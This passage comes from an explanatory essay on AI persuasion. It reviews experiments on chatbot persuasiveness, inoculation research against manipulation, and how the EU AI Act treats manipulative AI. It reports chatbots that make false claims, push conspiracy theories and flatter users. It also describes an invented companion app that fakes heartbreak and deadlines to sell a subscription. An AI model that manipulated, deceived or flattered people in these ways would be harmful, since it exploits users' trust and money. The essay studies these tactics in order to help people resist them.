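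The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Participants also rated the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it nearly 12 points lower. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

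This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on producing a lot of text quickly. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves are what persuade people, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The number of claims alone also doesn't easily explain the results for the coached debaters. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they ended up making only four or five. They were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or explained them better.

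In the last experiment, participants talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising funds for that charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so this result also seems to support the view that information persuades. But participants rated the AI higher on every tactic the researchers asked about, and the gap was larger for getting people to plan their gift and for building up commitment step by step than for information about what the gift would do. These ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but they are also consistent with the AI having used the commitment shortcut.

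### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

These contests compared an AI with people. Testing whether manipulation helps requires comparing a manipulative AI with a more honest one, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal. They instructed only the first to use manipulative cues, and told the second not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read the slanted information cards.

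In conversations about public policy, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of replies containing at least one manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model detectably better at changing opinions or getting people to sign a petition. With or without the instruction, the model beat the cards on both measures but did not lead to significantly more donations.

The results for the other two subjects were less uniform. In the finance experiments, the manipulative version more often strengthened people's existing views, but the two versions did about equally well at reversing views and at getting people to stake their bonus. In the health experiments, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than either the other version or the cards. The version not instructed to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. One possible reason is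 that the researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing. If so, an appeal to other people's experience, which is a familiar shortcut, strengthened views more than the model did.

The results also differed by cue. In the version of the paper that corrects a data-filtering error, people were less likely to come round to the model's view in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on their surroundings, such as the reliability of other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt and fear when it was already failing to persuade someone. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

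On the whole, the findings favour the information view, as does Sabour and colleagues' finding that a list of psychological tactics added almost nothing. But they don't show that manipulation is useless, because the tests that found no difference may have missed a real one, and the health result is a clear exception. The eight cues also leave out ordinary factual falsehoods, even though misrepresenting the facts is a recognised way to manipulate someone.

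### When the facts are false

The claims models make in these experiments are mostly true. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, apparently because models pushed for more facts ran short of accurate ones. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

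The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would also make 22 claims per conversation, nearly a third of them inaccurate.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims, or they may persuade better than true ones. To find out, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. The researchers also found that inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasiveness after controlling for the total number of claims, which is better evidence that false claims are a by-product.

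False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had roughly equal associations with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims gave them as strong a sense of having learned something as true ones did. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on epistemic vigilance to protect the public. People may well check what they hear against what they know, but on most policy questions they know too little to catch much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

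Research on conspiracy theories also supports this view. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. Psychologists had often held that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. Costello and colleagues suggested that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had failed because the evidence was too weak or didn't address what the person believed.

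This encouraging result seemed to show that facts persuade people when someone presents them well. Costello and a partly different team then tested whether AI could also promote conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), they had GPT-4o discuss theories that people were unsure about, arguing for the theory in some conversations and against it in others. It was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, but became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

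The two studies suggest that people do respond to the content of what a chatbot tells them, since the model lost much of its power to mislead when it had to stick to the truth. But this protection came from the researchers' restriction rather than from participants spotting falsehoods. A company or campaign that wants to mislead people will not restrict its chatbot this way, and a model may say false things even when told to be truthful. According to Nature Asia (2025), the chatbots in the election experiments made inaccurate claims despite explicit instructions to be truthful. Lin and colleagues found more of these claims when the model argued for right-leaning candidates.

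### When the number of arguments is itself a shortcut

People may have weighed the AI's 37 claims, or merely been impressed that there were so many. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, the psychologists who developed the elaboration likelihood model, published an experiment that distinguished between these possibilities. Each student read three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak. The proposal would affect some students personally but not others.

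When the proposal did not affect them, students were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even if the arguments were weak. The students apparently took the number of arguments as a sign of quality. When the proposal did affect them, additional strong arguments persuaded them more, but additional weak ones persuaded them less.

Most of the evidence above comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss an assigned policy, and many of them probably resembled the students with nothing at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) accept that their data can't settle which of three possible explanations accounts for the effect of claims: each claim may add a little persuasion, a larger number may make readers more likely to meet an argument that suits them, or the number itself may serve as a shortcut.

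Some findings count against the idea that readers use the number of arguments as a shortcut. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so readers were evidently not responding to length alone. Opinions that people form without much thought also tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect faded no faster than that of the human persuaders. After five to ten months, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. However, the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so the comparison is imprecise. Readers who use the shortcut would also probably notice claims more than words, since a list of figures looks more impressive than the same amount of padding.

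Participants' own reports are also weak evidence of learning. They said they learned more from the unrestricted AI, but people in these experiments felt they had learned from false claims too. Someone can feel well informed after reading a long reply without being able to repeat or defend anything in it.

### When people stop arguing back

Persuasion also depends on how much the other person resists. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which participants talked with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some participants believed they were talking with an AI, and others believed they were talking with a person.

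People who thought they were talking to a person argued back. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and ended up more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine, because they assume it won't budge. Arguing also strengthens people's existing beliefs by making them think of reasons for them, and people who only listen don't get that protection.

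To test the explanation, He and Jung told participants that the AI could change its mind or asked them to try to persuade it. In both cases, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI had no advantage when it sent a message that nobody could answer.

These results are hard to explain by information alone, because the persuader was an AI in both cases and only people's beliefs about it differed. They are still compatible with a more modest version of the view, in which the information may persuade people while silence removes an obstacle. Zakary Tormala, who worked on related research at Stanford University (2025), reports that people are more willing to hear an opposing view from an AI than from another person, and afterwards consider the other side a bit more reasonable. Listening to the other side is often good, but whether people are being open-minded or letting their guard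 down here depends largely on whether the AI is telling them the truth.

The label can't matter in every setting. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on a study in which belief fell whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI, perhaps because believers in a conspiracy theory are used to defending it and argue with anybody. In the contests with debaters, nobody told participants who their partner was, so the AI's lead there doesn't depend on an announcement. Its speed may have had a similar effect, though, because someone who receives 300 words as soon as she presses "send" has little chance to object to each point before she must reply.

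### From the laboratory to the world

Even if AI can persuade people in experiments, it may not have much influence outside them. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers can pay people to spend ten minutes discussing rail policy with a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will do it for nothing. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but much smaller than one might expect given that chatbots produce text for almost nothing.

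The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, 36% of the shift remained a month after the first conversation, and 42% a month after the second. In the contests with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. No detectable effect remained when people were asked again for a donation after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation is still remarkable, because many people forget a conversation with a stranger within a week. But it would decide an election only if the race was close and a great many voters had had the conversation.

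Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) agree with much of this. They add that people could learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far. They also cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective than other approaches at getting people to take political action. The donation experiment had a better result, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than voting.

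Simon's argument applies best to campaigns, which have to seek people out. It applies less well to the companies that run popular chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. Such a company could influence users by deciding which positions its model will argue for, and could do so over many conversations with the same person. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether users would tire of them. The experiments measured one conversation at a time, so they can't rule out a larger effect from repeated conversations.

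### How to separate information from its appearance

Repeating Petty and Cacioppo's experimental design with a chatbot could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would first have a separate group of people judge arguments on an issue, each on its own and with plenty of time, to identify the strong and weak ones. The chatbot would then use many or few arguments, either all strong or all weak, in replies of equal length, speed and polish. The weak arguments should contain as many names, dates and figures as the strong ones, but those details should have little to do with the conclusion.

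If people are using the number of arguments as a shortcut, a long series of weak arguments should persuade them nearly as well as a series of strong ones, whereas if they are responding to information, it should persuade them little and might even make the chatbot less persuasive. In half of the conversations, participants should also have something to lose, such as a week's pay that depends on the decision, since people who care about the result rely less on such shortcuts. Afterwards, the researchers could ask people to explain their new opinion to someone else, which would be hard for anyone who had noticed only the number of arguments.

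An experiment would have to vary the truth of the claims separately from their strength, because a false claim can be an excellent argument for anyone who believes it and a true claim can be irrelevant. If the strong arguments used true claims and the weak ones used false claims, the experiment couldn't separate people's tendency to weigh what a chatbot tells them from their ability to tell when it is wrong. People may be quite good at weighing what they are told and still need help recognizing false claims.

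## The view that people can be taught to resist

Teaching is one way to give people that help, and psychologists have been testing lessons in resisting persuasion since around 1960. People who take these lessons can keep using their shortcuts. Someone who has learned how shops fake scarcity can still assume that scarce things are often valuable, as long as she notices when the scarcity is fake.

### Inoculation

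The psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after meals. He assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. They avoid arguments against a truism like this one entirely, so they feel very sure of it but have no practice in defending it. McGuire compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy but has no resistance to infection.

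His remedy works like a vaccine. The person first has to feel some threat, meaning that she realises her belief is open to attack, because otherwise she sees no reason to prepare. She then hears an opposing argument that is strong enough to make her think but too weak to convince her. A refutation shows her what is wrong with it. She may also practise thinking up refutations herself.

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested the reading version of this on 168 students. One of the beliefs was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief, for example that check-ups catch illnesses early. A refutational defence mentioned two arguments against it, for example that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities, and refuted them in detail. The attack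 was a 600-word text claiming that modern research was beginning to show the belief was mistaken. To hide his purpose, McGuire told the students he was testing how well they could pick out the main point of a passage.

On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 among students who read nothing about the topic and 9.94 among those who read only the attack. Among students who read a refutation of the same arguments before the attack, belief averaged 12.16. The supportive defence raised belief to 13.48 when no attack followed, the highest figure in the experiment, but belief fell to 10.54 after an attack, so this defence gave little protection.

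The refutational defence had a serious weakness too. When the attack used arguments that the lesson had not covered, belief fell to 9.96, as if there had been no lesson. Belief stayed higher, at about 11.25, among students who had read both kinds of defence. McGuire thought that a refutation makes people want reasons for their belief, and the supportive text supplies them. In earlier studies, refutation alone had protected people against new arguments, but the attack came two days or a week after the lesson. He suspected that people need time to find reasons of their own.

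McGuire also warned against assuming that findings about truisms apply to controversial beliefs, or that findings about written attacks apply to attacks by friends or by an authority in the same room.

### Forewarning and persuasion knowledge

A forewarning gives people only the threat part of the lesson, by telling them that someone is about to try to persuade them. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled the experiments on such warnings in two meta-analyses. One covered opinions measured after the message, and the other covered opinions measured while people were still waiting for it.

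Once the message arrived, people who had been warned resisted it, apparently by thinking of support for their own view. Wood and Quinn cite an earlier review of 12 studies that found a modest correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance.

While they waited for the message, people on average moved towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was 0.37 in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. The shift was larger when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade (0.42) than when it gave only the topic and position (0.22). It disappeared if the experimenters cancelled the message. On topics with immediate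 consequences for them, people resisted even before the message came.

Warnings can help people resist persuasion, but a warned person looks for objections whether the persuader is right or wrong. A smoker who is on her guard against a tobacco advertisement may be just as wary of her doctor.

A warning also doesn't tell people what to look for. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want, what tactics they use, and how to cope with them. For example, a customer who knows that the sales assistant earns commission will give less weight to his opinion that the expensive coat suits her. *An Examination of Mediation*, a chapter on persuasion knowledge, describes coping as responding in a way that fits one's own goals, so the customer may recognize the flattery and still buy the coat because she needs one.

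People pick up much of this knowledge by dealing with sellers, and few have had long to learn how chatbots sell.

### Teaching techniques instead of claims

McGuire's difficulty with new arguments matters a great deal for AI, because a chatbot can make dozens of claims in one conversation and nobody can refute every possible claim in advance. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere have therefore turned to teaching people the techniques that manipulators use repeatedly in misleading messages. This also avoids some disputes about facts. A reader who knows nothing about schools or street safety can still notice that a politician has offered a false choice between better schools and safer streets.

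Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, tried this with Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. Players run a fake-news business and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They learn to impersonate people, stir up emotions, set groups against each other, spread conspiracy theories, discredit critics and bait people into reacting. The game draws on McGuire's idea that coming up with arguments may protect people better than reading them, because it takes more thought.

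About 14,000 players rated the reliability of several tweets before and after the game, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 3.00 to 2.30 for a tweet from a fake HBO account, from 2.47 to 1.97 for a conspiracy claim about Bitcoin, and from 2.37 to 1.92 for an attack on the mainstream media. The effect sizes (d) were 0.30 to 0.36. The effect was only 0.16 for a headline that set left against right, which the researchers tested later on 885 players. It was 0.52 when they averaged each player's ratings of the fake items.

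Ratings of two real news tweets hardly changed, which Roozenbeek and van der Linden take as a sign that players had not simply become more suspicious. But those tweets reported that Donald Trump wanted a border wall and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Most players already knew this, so even very suspicious players had little reason to doubt it. The researchers accept that familiarity may have affected the ratings.

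They also had no control group, because they thought it wrong to deny the game to half of its visitors. This makes one of their most encouraging results hard to interpret. Players who had found the fake items most believable improved most, but people who give unusually high ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time, whether or not they have played a game.

In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added a control group by randomly assigning about 200 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. Participants rated the reliability of 18 fake posts before and after playing. Ratings fell by 0.45 points among Bad News players and 0.09 among Tetris players, an effect size of d = 0.60. Bad News also made players more confident in their ratings, but only those who had come to trust the fake posts less. Because the test contained no real posts, the results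 don't show whether players' judgement improved or they became more distrustful in general.

### The videos and the YouTube test

A better test needs honest messages as well as manipulative ones. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues wrote pairs of fictitious posts on the same subject, one using a manipulation technique and one neutral. This let them measure discernment, here meaning the difference between people's ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts.

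They worked with Jigsaw, a Google unit, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video warns viewers about a technique, explains what is wrong with it, and then shows a harmless example, in one case from the cartoon series *Family Guy*. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or one about freezer burn, and then rated ten posts. The table shows how much each video improved discernment, as an effect size (d).

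| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the researchers repeated the experiment on emotional language about a year later, the effects were somewhat larger. But in every row, the video improved people's ability to recognise the technique more than their judgment of whom to trust or what to share. Viewers can apparently learn to identify a false choice and still partly believe it. The last column records only what people said they would share.

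Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which reached people who had not agreed to take a lesson. Nearly a million people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of about five cents each. Within a day, some of them saw a single headline and a question about which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

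Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often. The effect (Cohen's h, a counterpart of d for percentages) was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The video on false choices had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). This is a respectable result for five cents and a minute and a half. But every headline contained one of the two techniques, so viewers who had begun to see manipulation everywhere would also have scored well.

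### Boosting and nudging

In 2017, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguished nudges, which change the situation in which people choose, from boosts, which teach people a skill they can use as they see fit. The distinction helps explain why someone would choose teaching over an easier fix.

In the earlier example, a surgeon describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate. The hospital could nudge her patients by printing the death rate first on its consent forms. It could boost them by teaching them to convert any such rate into a number of people, so that "90% survive" becomes "10 of every 100 patients die". If the hospital later changes the form, the nudge stops working, but patients who have learned the skill can still use it, including at another hospital.

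Nudges often work on people who aren't paying attention, and some rely on the same biases that manipulators exploit. Boosts need people's cooperation because learning a skill takes some effort. This makes boosts more respectful of autonomy but harder to spread. The Bad News players were volunteers, and people who don't sign up may need the training more.

The main advantage of a boost with a commercial chatbot is that the seller doesn't control it. A shop designs its chatbot's window and has little reason to add a nudge that would reduce its sales, but a customer can use what she has learned in any shop.

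### A lesson against false urgency

To prepare people for a shopping chatbot that invents deadlines, a teacher might use the sale of a washing machine as the example in an inoculation lesson.

The teacher could create the threat by letting learners be fooled once. They choose a machine while the chatbot shows a warning that the discount ends in four minutes, and afterwards they see that the countdown restarts for each new customer.

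The weakened attack should be easy to see through. For example, a chatbot selling umbrellas might claim that the world will run out of them by midnight. Learners laugh at this, but it has the same structure as the warning about the washing machine.

In the refutation, learners then see why the appeal works and where it goes wrong. Rare things are often worth having, and real offers do end, so hurrying sometimes makes sense. But the deadline doesn't show whether the machine is any good, and here the only evidence for the deadline comes from the seller. Learners can look for the end date in the shop's written terms and compare prices elsewhere. They can also work out that if the deadline is real, waiting would cost them a £30 discount, which is a smaller mistake than spending £400 on the wrong machine.

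For practice, learners type their own replies to a simulated chatbot that keeps pushing for a sale. When they say they need time, it offers to hold the price for ten minutes. When they decline, it says another customer has the last machine in her basket. Learners have to say what has changed and what they would check.

Some of the practice deadlines should be genuine, such as a sale whose closing date appears in the terms. A learner who rejects those too has learned only to distrust deadlines, and will sometimes miss a real sale and pay more.

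### From posts to conversations

A skill learned on static posts may not work in a conversation with a chatbot. People in the video experiments knew to look for a technique because the researchers asked them about it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that people who pass such a test may not spot the technique unprompted. Someone asking a chatbot for help with a washing machine has even less reason to look for one.

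She may also find no single message to object to. A post contains its false choice in one sentence, but a chatbot can spread a tactic over several harmless questions, as in the home insurance example. To notice this, she has to keep track of the conversation and ask where it is leading.

The chatbot also adapts to her objections. If she says she dislikes pressure, it can agree, tell her to take all the time she needs, and switch to flattery. She then has only seconds to respond to a tactic the lesson didn't cover. McGuire's students did badly against new arguments when they had no time to prepare.

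To resist manipulation, people also have to act on what they recognise. Many people who said goodbye to a companion app knew they wanted to leave but kept answering anyway. A lesson may therefore need to have people practise ending a conversation as well as analysing it.

Lessons about manipulation techniques are also limited if chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. A made-up figure about a machine's energy use contains no emotional language or false choice. The user can catch it only by checking it or already knowing it is wrong, so lessons for AI users would also have to teach when to check.

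### A proposal to inoculate AI users

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (February 2026), Komissarov proposes adapting inoculation to AI. He is more concerned with ordinary assistants that flatter users, sound too certain, or make personal decisions for them than with AI that covertly tries to sell them something. He cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement.

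Komissarov expects learners to go through three phases. At first they are impressed and trust the AI too readily. Then it makes a serious mistake, such as inventing a citation, and their embarrassment serves as the threat in McGuire's theory. Finally they learn to decide case by case whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. He notes that this differs from classical inoculation because it builds a new ability instead of protecting an existing belief, and that it may take much longer than a 90-second video.

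He describes a programming course with 57 students that an AI voice agent helped teach. One student let the AI design a whole application. After it failed during a demonstration, the student took over planning the structure. The AI warmly praised another student's statistical method, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic error in it. The student who had been praised then made a habit of asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

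Komissarov reports no measured outcomes. His evidence is these two stories and informal classroom observations, and he used no control group or validated test of students' trust in AI. A second course, for the general public, had no results yet. He acknowledges these limits and presents the work as a theory for others to test.

The theory also has less support than Komissarov claims. Komissarov argues that students have to experience AI failures because being told about them is only a supportive defence, in McGuire's sense. But McGuire's supportive texts gave reasons for a belief and did not discuss any argument against it, so a teacher who explains how chatbots invent citations is doing something closer to forewarning. McGuire's successful refutations were also texts that students read, so his experiment cannot show that experience works better than instruction. Komissarov says the 2019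 study of Bad News showed that active lessons work better than passive ones, but the study had no passive version for comparison.

He does propose a suitable test. Researchers would randomly assign people to an inoculation course, a course that only explains AI's failings, or no course, and later observe how they use AI in practice. They would also check whether learning to resist one problem, such as flattery, helps with others. For the inoculation course, he suggests a game like Bad News in which players build their own flattering, misleading chatbot.

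## The view that protection must come from design and law

Critics think all of these lessons put the burden on the wrong people by leaving users to protect themselves. A company whose chatbot invents deadlines can end the practice for every customer at once, whereas teachers have to reach customers one by one.

The argument also fits the idea that shortcuts work in some surroundings and fail in others. Hurrying when an offer is about to end is sensible as long as sellers' deadlines are real. If the law prevents sellers from using fake deadlines, shoppers can keep relying on this shortcut without being taught to resist it.

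### Changing people or changing the system

Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make the best-known version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. The "i" stands for the individual and the "s" for the system. For obesity, for example, printing calorie counts on menus is an i-frame policy, while taxing sugar is an s-frame policy.

Chater and Loewenstein long believed that governments could solve many social problems cheaply by changing how individuals behave, but they now think this was a mistake. They write that the results have been "disappointingly modest", but they worry more that the approach led behavioural scientists to see policy problems as problems with individuals. This view suits companies that oppose reform, a point Bownds (2022) highlights in *How focusing on individual-level solutions has led behavioral public policy astray*. Chater and Loewenstein want behavioural scientists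 to use their skills to change systems instead.

A company that makes money from a pushy chatbot would lose some of that income under a ban but very little if schools taught people to resist manipulation, so it may be happy to sponsor the lessons. Google owns Jigsaw, which helped make the inoculation videos. This is not evidence of bad faith, and the videos did help people recognise manipulation. But once such lessons exist, a company can more easily blame customers for being fooled.

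Their scheme also classifies some design features as aimed at the individual rather than the system. A companion app that reminds users to take a break still earns more when they ignore the reminder. Charging a flat fee would change the system, because the company would no longer gain from each extra hour of use.

Their argument is about public policy in general, including climate change and addiction. It gives a reason to expect little from lessons about chatbots, but only tests of those lessons can show how well they work.

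### One person against a system that keeps trying

A chatbot can try again after every failure. Suppose each sales appeal works on 10% of untrained users, and an excellent lesson cuts this to 5%. Over 50 appeals, the chance that at least one works falls only from 99.5% to 92%.

This assumes that each appeal has an independent chance of success, but someone who has resisted ten compliments will probably resist the next. The value of the lesson also depends on how much harm each successful appeal does. If each one costs the user a few pounds, the lesson halves her losses. If a single success is enough to get her bank password, the lesson does little to protect her over 50 attempts.

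The system can also adapt to the lesson even if nobody at the company has heard of it. If schools teach people to distrust countdown timers, the timers will sell less, and software that favours whatever sells will switch to something else. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on an artificial player fitted to records of human choices. A company could do the same with records of people who had taken a lesson, although nobody knows how well this would work in conversation. Teachers would then have to find the new tactic, write a new lesson and reach everyone again.

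People also start with unequal skills. The European Commission, the EU's executive, points out that disadvantaged people usually have fewer resources and weaker digital skills, which makes exploitative AI harder for them to recognise or counteract. A seller can concentrate on whoever still falls for a tactic, but an enforced rule protects even a ten-year-old who has never heard of dark patterns.

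### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Legislators have a similar problem with adaptation, because a company can replace a forbidden tactic with one that isn't on the list. The EU's AI Act deals with this by defining forbidden manipulation largely by what it does to people. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Supply or use: someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the developer and a business that runs the system.
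- Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Examples are an image flashed too briefly to notice, a message built around a person's weaknesses, and a chatbot that impersonates a relative.
- Material distortion: the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
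- Significant harm: the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm must also plausibly result from the technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this causal link as a fifth condition.

The Commission thinks the ban also covers a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from users' feedback, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. A provider can defend itself by showing that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. The ban also extends to influence that people notice but can't resist, so it avoids the problem that nagging poses for definitions of manipulation as hidden influence.

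Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. An authority only has to show that the system exploits the vulnerability, materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't have to identify a forbidden technique or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

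Akbulut and colleagues point out that the law defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. A chatbot that undermines people's reasoning without seriously hurting anyone causes what they call process harm, but Article 5 does not prohibit this.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, the European Commission (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The law firm CMS explains that the penalties did not apply for the first six months because no authorities were yet in place to monitor compliance.

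National market surveillance authorities now enforce the bans. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them, and they can also investigate on their own initiative. A company can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly.

### A lonely man and a subscription

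In an invented case, Pavel, who is 45 and recently divorced, talks to a free companion chatbot every evening. It tells him that he is the most thoughtful person it knows. After three weeks it says that it will be heartbroken to lose him, and that his free access ends at midnight unless he subscribes for €15 a month. Pavel subscribes, although the free version has no time limit.

Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't help him, because the Commission says that loneliness can affect anyone and is therefore not a specific social or economic situation. It might apply if the app had exploited a disability or his recent unemployment. But exploiting loneliness can fall under Article 5(1)(a), and the false deadline looks like a deceptive technique. The company may say that nobody told the chatbot to invent the deadline. That defence would be weak if the company had trained the chatbot to sell subscriptions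 and never checked how it did so.

Material distortion is harder to establish. An authority has to show that the technique was likely to have this effect, but it doesn't have to prove that Pavel would otherwise have kept his money. It would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the app targets, but if the manipulation is highly personalised, it can consider the effect on Pavel himself.

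Suppose the company's records show that 4% of users subscribe after a plain offer and 9% after the heartbroken one. The plea evidently changes some people's decisions, but so would an honest discount, and nobody would say a discount impairs their judgement. The false deadline is better evidence of impaired judgement, because Pavel needed to know that he could wait and the deadline hid this from him. The company could reply that he knew the price, knew he was talking to a machine and was free to cancel.

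EU consumer law would help Pavel answer this. The Commission cites a 2024 judgment, *Compass Banca*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decision-making. The Court has also held that accurate information can mislead people if the seller presents it in a distorting way.

The case would probably fail on significant harm. Pavel loses €180 a year, and he can cancel. The Commission lists factors to weigh, such as how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people are affected. If 100,000 users subscribe for the same reason, the company takes €18 million a year from them. But the Commission also says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, so a large total of small losses may not be enough.

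The table compares Pavel's case with a milder and a more serious version. The verdicts are only likely, because authorities must judge each case on its facts.

| What the chatbot does | Material distortion | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chats pleasantly, states the price and accepts a refusal | No, this is lawful persuasion | No |
| Claims heartbreak and invents a deadline to sell a €15 subscription | Arguable | Unlikely |
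| Keeps using such tactics until he depends on it emotionally and has spent €10,000 | Likely | Likely |

Spending on that scale does happen. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man who paid an app $10,000 for the company of a virtual girlfriend, though that doesn't show that the app manipulated him. Emotional dependence can also count as harm, even without large payments. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. An app that is merely appealing and keeps people engaged, without causing unhealthy attachment, remains legal under Article 5.

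Even if Pavel's case fails under Article 5, the sale may be illegal. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm. An invented deadline that gets people to pay would be a fairly ordinary case for a consumer authority.

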